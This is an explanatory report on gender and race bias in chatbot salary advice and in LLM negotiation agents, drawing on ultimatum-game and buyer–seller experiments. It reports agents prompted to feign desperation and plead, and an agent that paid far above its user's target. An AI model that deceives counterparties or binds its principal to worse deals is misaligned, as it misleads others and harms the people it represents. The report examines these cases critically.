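### What $5,820 could cost over 30 years

Differences in starting pay can grow because employers often give raises as a percentage of current salary. As an illustration, suppose that a woman starts on $5,820 less than a man, both receive 3% raises every year, and both stay for 30 years. The total difference is

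5,820 × (1.03³⁰ − 1) / 0.03 ≈ $277,000.

By the last year, she earns about $13,700 less than him. If only a quarter of the advised gap ends up in the contract, her starting salary is $1,455 lower and the total is about $69,000. The average covers models with very different gaps, so the table repeats the calculation for the smallest and largest gaps and for Study 1.

| Gap in the advice | 30-year total if all of it reaches the contract | 30-year total if a quarter does |
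|---|---|---|
| $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) | $76,000 | $19,000 |
| $2,408 (Study 1) | $115,000 | $29,000 |
| $5,820 (average of Study 2) | $277,000 | $69,000 |
| $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | $757,000 | $189,000 |

These totals don't adjust for inflation. If the 3% raises only match inflation, the loss on a $5,820 gap is $174,600 in starting-year dollars, or $43,650 if a quarter of the gap remains in the agreed salaries. The calculation also assumes that neither person changes jobs or renegotiates, though doing either could shrink or enlarge the difference.

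How much of the gap reaches the contract depends on how far the candidate adopts the recommended target and how far her target moves the final salary. If she moved halfway towards the model's figure and the employer's counteroffers halved the remaining effect, a quarter of the gap would reach the contract. Born and colleagues observed neither step. They cite decades of research showing that expectations before a negotiation influence its outcome, but say the effects of the AI advice depend on whether people follow it.

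### How far people follow AI advice

OpenAI's *Equipping workers with insights about compensation* reports that Americans send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages, compensation or earnings, though many of these may be requests for information rather than for help with a negotiation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyses about 38,000 conversations in which users asked what they should do in their own lives, and finds that 26% concerned work and careers. Anthropic notes that transcripts don't record what users did afterwards.

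Participants in a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters including careers, according to *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models. Fortune (2025) describes a survey in which 18% of employees got salary information from AI assistants, and 27% of those said it had inflated their expectations. This inflation makes the harm to women harder to judge, because a woman may receive a lower figure than a man would and still ask for more than she would have without the chatbot.

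Self-reports can overstate the influence of advice, so experiments that assign it at random are more informative. In the one closest to the question here, *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants then saw either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI and could revise their choices. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the recommendations. Most people moved towards the advice, but those who revised their choices went only about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

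If the same 37% applied to salary targets, a $5,820 gap in advice would lead to a gap of about $2,150 between women's and men's targets, before the employer responded. If final salaries then moved by half as much as targets, the gap in salaries would be about 18% of the gap in advice, somewhat less than the quarter in the illustration. Job candidates may give the advice more weight, because they may have no figure in mind when they ask a chatbot what to request, whereas participants in the pension experiment had already chosen a portfolio.

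A bargaining experiment suggests that it matters whether people see a model's advice before or after they settle on an offer. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one version of the game, the model proposed an offer that the player could send, edit or ignore. Players used these suggestions for 54.9% of their offers and sent 70.6% of those suggestions unchanged, so about 39% of all offers were the model's own. In another version, players wrote an offer before the model commented on it, and only 30.5% changed it in response. A candidate who asks "What should I ask for?" is more like a player in the first version, while one who asks whether $130,000 is reasonable is more like a player in the second. Players had only 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the model,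 so they probably relied on it less than a candidate with a week to prepare would.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody, and neither kind of advice changed what they chose. This is a reason not to assume that advice always changes behaviour, but it isn't good evidence about salary targets. People may have firm views about how generous they want to be, whereas a candidate who asks for a salary figure usually wants to learn what the market pays.

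The advice may matter less than whether the candidate negotiates at all. Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) tested encouragement and coaching, without AI advice, in a field experiment on salary negotiation. Women responded more strongly than men to both, which helped to narrow gender gaps. HR Dive reports that encouragement increased negotiation rates and pay more than coaching did, contrary to the predictions of most of the 117 academics the researchers consulted. A chatbot that persuades a woman to negotiate could therefore raise her pay even if it recommends a lower target to her than to a man.

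Chatbots may not be especially good at preparing a woman to negotiate. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared a purpose-built AI coach, ChatGPT and a written handbook among 267 people. The purpose-built coach reduced fear the most, but the handbook left people feeling more empowered than either AI did. The experiment measured how ready people felt, but not what they later negotiated.

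A paired audit gives women and men the same prompt, so it also misses differences in advice that come from what they write. IBTimes UK's *More Women Are Turning to AI for Financial Advice* reports on a working paper from MIT and Stanford that collected real money questions from 952 American adults and sent them to GPT-5.2. In one test, the model recommended 1.5 percentage points less in diversified funds to women, and 0.96 points of that came from what the women had written. The rest appeared when the researchers added "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to prompts that gave no other hint of gender. This independently supports an effect of gender itself, though in investment advice rather than salary advice. If women and men also ask different questions about their jobs, the gap in everyday use may be larger than an audit suggests, though some of the extra gap would reflect real differences in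 what they want to know.

### Where in training the gap might arise

Scripps News attributes the gap to patterns in the models' training data. This is plausible, but Born and colleagues say their design can't identify the source, and they list several candidates.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that may mention childcare more often in connection with working mothers or report lower salaries for women. Developers then train the model further on human judgments of its answers. If the judges prefer advice about parental leave when the user is a woman, the model can learn to offer it. Born and colleagues suggest that the models may be giving each user the advice that user is likely to approve of. This would fit the second stage of training, but their audit doesn't test the explanation.

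The causes could also lie outside training. A company can add a system prompt that tells the model to personalise its advice, and the way software selects the model's words can enlarge a small difference. Suppose a model answers $150,000 with a probability of 51% for a man and 49% for a woman, and otherwise answers $145,000. Sampling from these probabilities produces an average gap of $100, but always choosing the more likely answer produces a gap of $5,000.

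The tenfold difference between the four models suggests that internet text is not the whole explanation, since developers draw on much of the same material. Pretraining could still contribute to the difference, because developers select and filter that material differently.

Born and colleagues propose three ways to find out: changing the training data under controlled conditions, examining the model's internal workings, and comparing checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. A developer could do the last fairly easily by running the same 20,000 queries on copies saved before and after the training on human judgments. If the earlier copy already recommended less to women, the gap would have begun in pretraining. Outside researchers can make this comparison only if the developer releases both copies.

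## Buyers and sellers with a stated gender and race

A job candidate can ignore a chatbot's advice, but someone who sends an AI agent to bargain may have to accept the deal it makes. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user had hoped to spend $500. If a model runs the other side too, the agents may settle the price before any person sees an offer. A demographic cue can then disadvantage the principal, the person for whom an agent negotiates, by changing how her own agent bargains or how the other agent treats her.

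In *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems*, Khaki and Choi (2026) used GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in a game between buyers and sellers. Each player had a stated gender (woman or man) and race (White, Black, Asian or Latino), which makes eight identities and 64 possible pairings of buyer and seller.

### How two agents reach a price

A common version of the buyer–seller game comes from *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), which introduced the NegotiationArena test platform. The seller has one object that cost 40 to produce, and the buyer will pay at most 60. The surplus is 20, so each one-unit increase in price moves 5% of it from the buyer's profit to the seller's.

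*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same limits and a fictional currency called ZUP. Neither agent knows the other's limit. The seller makes the first offer, and the agents have ten turns. On each turn, an agent reasons privately, writes a message, and then proposes a price, accepts the last one or ends the talks.

In one game, the seller opened at 80 and pleaded hardship. The buyer dismissed this as a tactic in its private reasoning and offered 40. Later, the buyer had raised its offer to 48, and the seller begged for 50 as a final price. The buyer could have paid up to 60. It considered pushing for a lower price but accepted 50 in case the seller walked away, so each side made 10.

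If the seller had known the buyer's race or gender, it might have opened at 90, conceded more slowly or refused to go below 52. Any of these changes could affect its profit, so an experiment has to record the offers as well as the profit to show which step produced a gap.

A profit figure also depends on how the experimenter treats failed negotiations. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a more recent test of 13 models, found that 12 of them obtained a larger share of the surplus as sellers than as buyers, by a median of 3.7 percentage points. But sellers closed fewer deals. GLM 5.1, for example, reached agreement in every feasible negotiation as a buyer and in 90.2% as a seller. An agent that wins 55% of the surplus when it closes, and closes 90.2% of the time, would average 49.6% if failures count as zero. An agent that bargains harder against one group could therefore look successful in its completed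 deals while earning less overall.

Sellers had the advantage in *TERMS-Bench*, whereas models on the 2024 platform consistently did better as buyers, with GPT-4 paying an average of only 41. Findings about GPT-4 Turbo in one role may therefore not apply to current agents.

### Blind and aware negotiations

Khaki and Choi compared negotiations that were blind to gender and race with negotiations in which an agent knew the other player's gender and race. Sellers who knew these details about the buyer made more profit than in the blind games, and so did buyers who knew them about the seller. The paper's abstract gives the direction of this effect but not its size.

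When the surplus is fixed, any gain for the informed side in a completed deal reduces the other side's profit. Both sides can't gain in the same negotiation, so the result doesn't predict what happens when each agent has information about the other side. In online shopping, it is probably more common for only one side to have this information. A company's sales agent has no gender or race, but it may have the customer's name from her account. If the result holds there, it favours the company.

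Discrimination is a difference between groups, and comparing aware with blind games averages over the groups. An agent's profit from knowing someone's race is therefore not proof of discrimination. In the invented prices below, two sellers each gain one unit from awareness.

| Seller | Price to buyers from group A | Price to buyers from group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to identity | 50 | 50 | 50 |
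| Aware, treats the groups alike | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Aware, charges group B more | 50 | 52 | 51 |

Only the last seller discriminates. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to work out how much awareness raises the price for each group and then subtract one increase from the other:

(aware price for B − blind price for B) − (aware price for A − blind price for A).

This comes to 0 for the seller who treats the groups alike and 2 for the one who doesn't. The formula includes the blind prices because the groups may pay different amounts even when the seller doesn't know the buyer's identity. For example, an agent told that it is a Latina buyer might make higher offers than one told that it is a White man, which would be a difference in simulated demand.

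Khaki and Choi write of mitigating biases and empowering underrepresented groups, which implies that some groups did worse than others. This difference between groups is the evidence that bears on discrimination. The overall benefit of awareness adds little, since it could occur even if every group did equally well.

Adding a sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer whatever the sentence says, as stating pronouns may have done in the audit by Geiger and colleagues. A seller could therefore treat the groups alike and still earn more when the prompt states race and gender. A good control would tell the seller something irrelevant about the buyer, for example that she is left-handed. If the seller's profit rose by as much as it did with race and gender, the explanation would be that any description of the opponent raises it.

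*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the informed agents were exploiting what they knew. It told agents what the other side valued in a negotiation over several terms, which is much more useful than a demographic label. The agents understood this information and mentioned it early in their reasoning, but it did not reliably improve their results. Their agreements depended heavily on the opening offers.

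The label may shift the opening offer, and later bargaining may never fully correct the shift. This is a simpler explanation than agents using their opponent's race strategically, which would be odd given that they can't benefit from knowing their opponent's preferences. The two experiments used different games, so this explanation is a guess, but comparing first offers in blind and aware games would test it.

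If the informed agents did charge some groups more, the difference would be hard to defend as accurate statistical discrimination. Every buyer in the game has a limit of 60, so race and gender don't predict what a buyer can pay. A human seller might claim that members of one group are usually willing to pay more. The model doesn't know that the limits are equal, and it may be applying an association of this kind that it learned from human text.

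For direct comparisons between groups, the 2024 audit by Salinas and colleagues is more informative, although it collected advice about a named person rather than negotiated prices. The advice was systematically worse for names associated with racial minorities and with women, and worst for names associated with Black women. This pattern held across several models, including GPT-4. If a buyer's agent opened with the lower offer suggested for such a seller, bargaining would start from a lower price because of her name. The audit didn't measure how much of that difference she would recover by bargaining.

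Later results are less uniform. Khern-am-nuai (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to set hourly rates for 60,000 profiles from an online freelancing platform. The 480,000 recommendations showed no evidence of gender discrimination, but they did show geographic gaps of 19.5% to 130.4% and age premiums of up to 46%. Some of the geographic gap might reflect local wages. A freelancer's profile gives a model much more information for setting a rate than a name does, which may be why the study found no gender discrimination.

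### Temperament as a yardstick

A gap of one unit in a game worth 20 is easier to judge when compared with how far other instructions can move the price. Jeon and colleagues told agents how to behave instead of who they were. They wrote prompts for six temperaments and a control with no assigned personality, and six models played 1,737 rounds. They seem to have run nearly every combination of two models and two prompts once, since that would take 6 × 6 × 7 × 7 = 1,764 rounds. Each average below covers about 250 rounds, and the shares are calculated from the prices.

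| Temperament | Average price as seller | Seller's surplus share | Average price as buyer | Buyer's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | 80% | 46.38 | 68% |
| Cunning | 55.08 | 75% | 47.04 | 65% |
| Selfish | 51.57 | 58% | 49.04 | 55% |
| Control | 47.54 | 38% | 50.99 | 45% |
| Desperate | 47.50 | 38% | 46.74 | 66% |
| Cooperative | 43.88 | 19% | 52.39 | 38% |
| Altruistic | 43.63 | 18% | 52.33 | 38% |

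A competitive seller got 12.33 units more than an altruistic one, a difference equal to 62% of the surplus. A demographic gap of one unit would be about a twelfth as large. It could still matter more to a buyer, because she can choose her agent's temperament but not her own race, and she may pay the extra unit on every purchase.

If a model associates women with cooperation, telling an agent that it is a woman could make it behave a little like the cooperative seller in the table. Moving a tenth of the way from competitive to cooperative would lower the price by 1.2. Neither experiment tested this, but a future one could by having people rate the tone of the messages without knowing the agent's persona.

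The choice of model mattered even more than temperament. As sellers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55.05 and Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 40.07, about its production cost. Since Gemini sold for 50 or more in some rounds, it must have sold below cost in others. Khaki and Choi tested how identity affected a weak bargainer, GPT-4 Turbo, which sold at an average of 43.73, the second-lowest price, and bought at an average of 52.03, the highest.

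Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, also found that set-up choices had the largest effects. Changing which company's model played the seller moved the division of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 1.4 to 3.6 units on a surplus of 20. The level of patience specified in the prompt had the strongest influence, accounting for 90% of the explained variation.

Prices varied widely around the averages. The average price was 41.35 in the rounds that Jeon and colleagues counted as buyers' wins (those with a price below 50) and 59.53 in sellers' wins, and only 96 rounds ended at 50. Most games therefore gave nearly everything to one side. These figures imply a standard deviation of at least 8.8, so an experimenter would need about 1,200 games per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one unit. Using one model without assigned temperaments would probably reduce that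 number, but a few dozen games for each of eight identities could still easily miss a real gap or produce an apparent one by chance.

A game about a single price probably also exaggerates the rewards of aggression. *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) ran 1,500 simulations with agents given personalities based on the Big Five, psychology's standard five-trait model. When the negotiation covered more issues and the two sides valued them differently, agents agreed more often and aggressive bargaining gained less. A competitive persona might therefore help less in negotiating a job offer, which involves several issues, than in negotiating the price of a used bicycle.

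### Telling the buyer to plead

Khaki and Choi also gave buyer agents an additional persona meant to improve their bargaining, and found that it could mitigate the biases. They prompted the buyer to "pretend to be desperate" and to plead and beg to spend less, according to *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI.

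The temperament experiment supports the idea that pleading lowers the price. Desperate buyers paid 46.74 on average and control buyers 50.99, a saving of 4.25, or 21% of the surplus. Such instructions also seem to affect the GPT-4 Turbo family. *Mimicking Human Emotions*, an earlier version of that experiment, included a preview of the model and found that it responded to assigned personas.

But the buyers in the temperament experiment had no stated race or gender, so pleading worked even though there was no bias to correct. It gives an agent more bargaining power no matter whom the agent represents. Suppose one group of buyers pays 50, another pays 52, and pleading takes 4 off the price. If only the second group pleads, it pays 48 and appears to have overcome the bias. If both groups plead, the first pays 46 and the gap of 2 returns. A fair test of the remedy would give the persona to every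 group and check whether the gap narrows. OwnYourAI reports that disparities persisted after the conditioning, as one would expect from this example.

It is also unclear why the disadvantaged buyer should have to beg. In the temperament experiment, competitive buyers paid 46.38, about the same as desperate ones, and cunning buyers paid 47.04, so an agent could apparently have got a similar discount by bargaining hard. That might not work as well for an agent presented as a woman, but Jeon and colleagues didn't give the buyers in that experiment a gender, so their results can't show whether it would.

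Sellers gained nothing from pleading. Desperate sellers averaged 47.50 and control sellers 47.54. The wording may be partly responsible, because the instructions in the paper's printed game tell the seller to beg to reduce the amount it has to spend, which makes sense only for a buyer. Still, on this evidence, pleading offers little to a Black woman selling her car, the kind of person who fared worst in the audit by Salinas and colleagues.

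Whichever seller the buyer faces pays for her discount. That may be a company whose agent overcharged her, but it could also be a small trader whose agent treated everyone alike. Both lose money because the persona lowers the price even when the seller's agent is unbiased.

The buyer faces other problems. She has to know that her group tends to get worse prices, and she or the company that supplies her agent has to add the prompt. Her agent then feigns distress in her name, and she may be held responsible for the deception if the seller finds out. OwnYourAI raises the concern that such a remedy shifts the burden of dealing with bias onto the user. If mainly women and minorities used it, the records of their negotiations would also fill with pleading, which later models might learn from.

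Profit doesn't capture differences in tone, which deserve separate attention. Chicago Booth's *How Your Identity Might Shape Your Next Negotiation* reports that human used-car sellers wrote less politely to Black and East Asian buyers, even though final prices did not differ. A remedy that equalised prices by making some buyers beg would still treat buyers unequally.

Pleading may also stop working. A seller who believes the buyer is desperate could conclude that she has no other options and hold out for a higher price, and Jeon and colleagues warn that excessive emotional pressure can lead the other side to refuse. If she withheld her race and gender from the seller's agent, she would not have to plead at all. This would match the blind condition in Khaki and Choi's experiment, where the seller made less profit, though in practice her name or way of writing might still reveal her identity.

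## Gendered players in the ultimatum game

In the buyer–seller games, the experimenter sets the most a buyer can pay, whereas in the ultimatum game the player decides which offers to refuse. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, say $10. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Because she can't make a counteroffer, the smallest amount she accepts is her reservation value, and her skill at haggling doesn't affect it.

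A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but human responders often refuse low offers, and proposers seem to expect this. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, pooled 875 offers from experiments in several countries. Of these, 71% were for between 40% and 50% of the money, and only 3.8% were for less than 20%.

### Reading acceptance from word probabilities

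*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) simulated responders with five of OpenAI's GPT models. These models are now obsolete, but the method is still useful. A typical prompt states that Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4, then breaks off after "Ms. Huang decides to". "Mr." and "Ms." indicate the players' genders, and the surnames suggest their ethnicities.

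The researchers could have let the model finish the sentence many times and counted the answers. Instead, they read the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible endings:

P(accept) = p("accept") / (p("accept") + p("reject")).

If the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.30, "reject" 0.60 and all other endings 0.10, Ms. Huang's acceptance probability is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.60), or 33%. This is the rate that repeated sampling would eventually approach, so it contains no sampling noise.

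The denominator, 0.90 in this example, is the share of usable answers. Aher and colleagues adjusted the wording of their prompts until this share was close to 1, and only then checked how often responders accepted. This kept them from choosing the wording that gave the most human-looking results. For the largest model, the share of usable answers was 99.5%.

The experiment used 10,000 pairs of players, formed by combining "Mr." and "Ms." with 500 surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups. Each model received one prompt for every combination of pair and offer, with eleven possible offers from $0 to $10, for a total of 110,000 prompts per model.

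Only the largest model behaved like people do in the game. Its responders almost always accepted offers of half the money or more and rarely accepted offers of $1 or nothing. The smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at nearly the same rate. They may have completed the sentence without connecting the amount to what people consider unfair.

The largest model may also have memorized more about the game. Aher and colleagues say the training data almost certainly described the experiments they simulated. To address this, they wrote new versions of the other three experiments in their paper, but not of the ultimatum game. The human-like acceptance rates could therefore come partly from published results.

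### Mr. and Ms. at a $2 offer

In the largest model, simulated men accepted $2 from a woman with an average probability of 60%, compared with 20% for simulated women offered $2 by a man. Pairs of men and pairs of women had similar acceptance rates.

The 40-point gap comes from changing both players' genders at once, but the result for same-gender pairs is enough to separate the two effects. Let x be the percentage of offers accepted in those pairs. Averaged over male and female proposers, men accept (x + 60)/2 percent of offers and women accept (x + 20)/2 percent, so men accept 20 points more often whatever x is. By the same arithmetic, responders accept women's offers 20 points more often than men's.

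In the salary audits, models recommended lower figures to women, but here the simulated women held out for more than the simulated men did. Refusing costs them money in a single game, because a woman who accepts $2 20% of the time earns $0.40 on average, while a man who accepts it 60% of the time earns $1.20. But a proposer who anticipates her refusals has a reason to offer more. A man who offers her $2 would keep only $1.60 on average, compared with $4.80 for a woman who offers a man $2.

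The difference between genders was statistically significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶), but such a low p-value is easy to obtain with thousands of prompts and noise-free probabilities. The distributions are more informative. Across the 2,500 combinations of names in each mixed pairing, the acceptance probabilities for men answering women barely overlapped with those for women answering men. The title affected acceptance so much that changing the surnames rarely closed the gap.

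### From a dislike of inequality to a refusal

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a standard model of why people turn down money. A player's utility depends on her own payoff and on how it compares with the other player's:

U = own − a × max(other − own, 0) − b × max(own − other, 0).

The parameter *a* measures how much a player dislikes getting less than the other player, and *b* measures how much she dislikes getting more. A purely selfish player has *a* = *b* = 0.

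The smallest acceptable offer follows from a. Set the total to 1 and let the proposer offer a share s below one half. If the responder accepts, she gets s and the proposer gets 1 − s, which puts her behind by 1 − 2s. Her utility is

s − a(1 − 2s).

If she refuses, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore accepts when s − a(1 − 2s) is at least 0, which rearranges to

s ≥ a / (1 + 2a).

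The smallest acceptable share is 0.5/2 = 25% for a = 0.5 and 0.6/2.2 ≈ 27.3% for a = 0.6. The table adds the other values that Fehr and Schmidt used to match human experiments and the distribution they assumed, as summarised in Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022).

| Dislike of being behind (a) | Smallest acceptable share | Out of $10 | Assumed share of people |
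|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% | $2.50 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 27.3% | $2.73 | – |
| 1 | 33.3% | $3.33 | 30% |
| 4 | 44.4% | $4.44 | 10% |

Even an increase from 0.5 to 0.6 can decide whether there is a deal. If the proposer offers 26%, a responder at 0.5 accepts, but a responder at 0.6 refuses and both players get nothing. In the negotiation over the marketing manager's salary, where the surplus was $40,000, the same increase would raise the lowest acceptable salary from $110,000 to about $110,900. This assumes that the candidate knows the employer's limit and compares her gain with the employer's.

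A small change in a, the simulated party's dislike of being behind, has the greatest effect on the smallest acceptable share when a is low. Moving from 0 to 0.1 raises that share by 8.3 percentage points, but moving from 1 to 1.1 raises it by only one. A persona that slightly changes a will therefore have the most effect on a party that would otherwise accept almost any offer.

The formula gives another way to interpret the results of Aher and colleagues. A responder accepts $2 out of $10 only if their a is at most 1/3. The acceptance rates would then mean that a was at most 1/3 for 60% of men facing women, but for only 20% of women facing men. The formula doesn't fit the results perfectly, because a is supposed to describe the responder, and in the simulation the proposer's gender mattered too.

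### Joseph and Kelly in Gemma-7B

In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) estimated both parameters for Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. The model played proposer and responder with totals of 2 to 10 units of money, offering only whole units. The researchers ran each configuration 100 times, either without a gender or with the model playing Joseph (he/him) or Kelly (she/her).

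Average offers were between 46% and 48% of the total in every pairing of genders. These offers are close to the most even splits possible in whole units, since 3, 5, 7 and 9 units cannot be divided equally. A proposer who always offered half, rounded down, would average 45.6% across the nine totals.

For responders, the researchers recorded the lowest offer the model accepted more than half the time. This threshold averaged about 1.52 units of money for male responders and 1.46 for female ones. The 0.06-unit difference is 0.6% of a 10-unit total, and the paper reports no significance test for it. In the GPT simulation, by contrast, women were harder to satisfy than men.

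Giving the responder a name and pronouns seems to have affected the threshold more than which gender they indicated. The threshold was close to 1 unit without a name and pronouns, and either persona raised it by about half a unit. That increase was roughly eight times the difference between Joseph's and Kelly's thresholds.

For the version without gender, Corazzini and colleagues estimate a at 0.454 and b at 0.542. The estimate of b fits the generous offers. A proposer who is ahead and gives away one unit loses that unit but narrows the gap by two, which is worth 2b. If b is above 0.5, the proposer prefers to keep giving until the split is equal.

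The estimate of a is harder to reconcile with the model's behaviour. Under the formula, an a of 0.454 implies a smallest acceptable share of 23.8%, so the responder should refuse 1 or 2 units out of 10, but the researchers report that it accepted any positive offer. The use of whole units probably explains part of the discrepancy. One unit is 10% of a total of 10 but 33% of a total of 3, and it averages 21% across the nine totals. A responder who always accepts the smallest possible offer could have an a of 0, but the experiment could not detect this without lower offers.

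Corazzini and colleagues call Gemma's a of 0.454 substantially lower than human values, which they put at 0.6 to 1.0. They also say that Gemma reverses the usual human pattern, because its b is larger than its a. Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis of 40 articles supports neither claim well. The average human a is 0.467, almost the same as Gemma's, and a exceeds b in only about 40% of the pairs of estimates. The average human b is 0.331, so Gemma's dislike of being ahead does look unusually strong.

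This comparison is rough, because estimates of *a* for humans tend to be higher in strategic games than in individual choices. A responder who accepts any positive offer would also be unusual, whatever the fitted value of *a*. Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude in *Social Preferences* that purely self-interested people are a minority.

Corazzini and colleagues suggest that gender effects arise mainly in social situations, because gender made almost no difference in a separate gambling task. But a different model, Qwen, did the gambling task, so the difference in results could come from the model rather than the task.

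### Two human experiments that disagree

Two experiments on gender in the ultimatum game appeared in the same issue of *Economic Inquiry*. *Chivalry and Solidarity in Ultimatum Games* (Eckel and Grossman, 2001) found that women were more likely than men to accept a given offer, and that responders were more likely to accept an offer if it came from a woman. Eckel and Grossman called the second result chivalry. *Gender Differences in the Ultimatum Game* (Solnick, 2001) found that responders of both genders demanded more from women than from men.

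The two experiments also had conflicting results for women who played with women. The table gives the rejection rates for both experiments, as compiled in *Gender Differences in Preferences* (Croson and Gneezy, 2009). The counts for Solnick's experiment are calculated from those rates and the numbers of pairs reported in *Revisiting gender differences in ultimatum bargaining* (Li, Qin and Houser, 2018).

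| Proposer and responder | Eckel and Grossman | Solnick |
|---|---|---|
| Man to man | 18.8% | 4.5% (1 of 22) |
| Woman to man | 9.4% | 6.3% (1 of 16) |
| Man to woman | 17.2% | 0.0% (0 of 14) |
| Woman to woman | 3.1% | 23.1% (3 of 13) |

Croson and Gneezy suggest that women respond more than men to the social setting. In Eckel and Grossman's experiment, players sat across an aisle from a group of four possible partners. In Solnick's experiment, a curtain separated the players, who knew only each other's first names, and responders stated the lowest offer they would accept before seeing the actual offer. Rejection rates differed between the two experiments by an average of 18.6 percentage points for women and 8.7 for men.

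This explanation is plausible, but Solnick's percentages are based on five refusals in total. Women refused three offers from women and none from men. If the proposer's gender made no difference, all three refusals would still come from the 13 all-female pairs about 10% of the time. Rejection rates also depend on how generous the offers were, so responders' stated minimums are better evidence of what they demanded.

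Later evidence suggests a small difference or none. Li, Qin and Houser repeated Solnick's experiment at a large American university and a large Chinese one, and found little evidence of gender differences at either. In *Differences in the Economic Decisions of Men and Women*, Eckel and Grossman (2008) reviewed ultimatum games and related experiments and found no consistent evidence that women and men behave differently.

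### Fidelity to a mixed record

The GPT simulation matches each of the 2001 experiments on one point and differs from it on another. Simulated responders accepted women's offers more readily than men's, as in Eckel and Grossman's experiment but not in Solnick's. The simulated women accepted offers less readily than the simulated men, which matches Croson and Gneezy's reading of Solnick but not Eckel and Grossman's result. Aher and colleagues note that their findings are consistent with chivalry, and that human gender differences vary between studies, times and cultures.

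Human results vary so much that an auditor who chooses the benchmark after seeing the simulation can find a study to support almost any direction. A better benchmark is the human experiment whose conditions are closest to the prompt. Players in the GPT simulation knew each other only by title and surname, which is closer to Solnick's design, where a curtain separated the players, than to one where they saw each other across an aisle. Gender made little difference in the later replication of Solnick's design. Compared with that result, a 40-point gap looks like what Aher and colleagues call a distortion, a systematic difference between simulated and human behaviour.

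The size of the distortion is uncertain because the 40 points apply to a $2 offer, while the human rejection rates cover the offers that proposers made, most of which were probably higher. A fair comparison would use human acceptance rates at $2 for each pairing of genders.

The largest GPT model could still be faithful in a more limited sense, because its acceptance rates rose with the offer much as human rates do, and that human result is well established. This doesn't validate the differences between its simulated women and men. In Corazzini and colleagues' result, by contrast, the gap of 0.06 units may be close to the human difference, but the responder without a gender accepted offers that many people would refuse.

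A direct test would vary the setting as well as the names, with the players face to face in one prompt and separated by a curtain in another. If Croson and Gneezy are right, and the model reproduces human behavior, female responders should change their answers between the two settings more than male responders do. If the replication is more accurate, the gender gap with the curtain should be close to zero.

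## Agents instructed by real men and women

In the ultimatum and buyer–seller games, the experimenters assigned the players' genders, so any gender difference came from the model. When real people instruct agents, a difference could also come from the instructions, since women and men may write different ones. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained over a used car. The results varied with the writers' gender and personality, although the agents were told neither.

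### Two playbooks for one car

Each participant wrote two "strategic playbooks", one for an agent buying a 2020 Toyota Camry and one for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. These reservation values left a surplus of $4,000. Before submitting their playbooks, participants saw good and bad examples and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

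Each participant's bonus was the average surplus their two agents obtained, divided by 1,000, with a failed negotiation counted as zero. Someone whose agents got half the surplus in both roles earned $2. The bonus gave everyone the same goal, so differences in how much people wanted the car should not have affected the results. But an extra $100 in both roles added only ten cents to the bonus, so some of the variation may reflect how much effort people made.

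eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated buyers, gives the sample sizes. There were 299 people in the agent arm and 304 in a comparison arm, where pairs of people bargained over the same car in real time. All the agents ran on the same model, for up to 12 rounds. They played a round robin, in which each buyer agent meets many seller agents. If every buyer agent met every other participant's seller agent once, that would make 89,102 negotiations.

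A person who bargains once may do well because of skill, a weak opponent or luck. Having each agent face many opponents makes it possible to separate these, by treating the seller's surplus share as a sum:

seller's share = average + effect of the seller's author + effect of the buyer's author + remainder.

According to eLLMo, the effects of the two playbook authors account for about 73% of the variation. eLLMo attributes the rest to randomness in the model, but that remainder would also include the effects of playbooks that work unusually well or badly against each other.

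The 73% has no equivalent in the human arm, where each person had one partner, so it can't show that the person matters more when agents bargain than when people do. The overall spread of outcomes is comparable. eLLMo reports 16.5% higher variance for agents, which makes the standard deviation about 8% larger. This modest difference fits the paper's own cautious wording better than eLLMo's claim that delegation "amplified" human differences.

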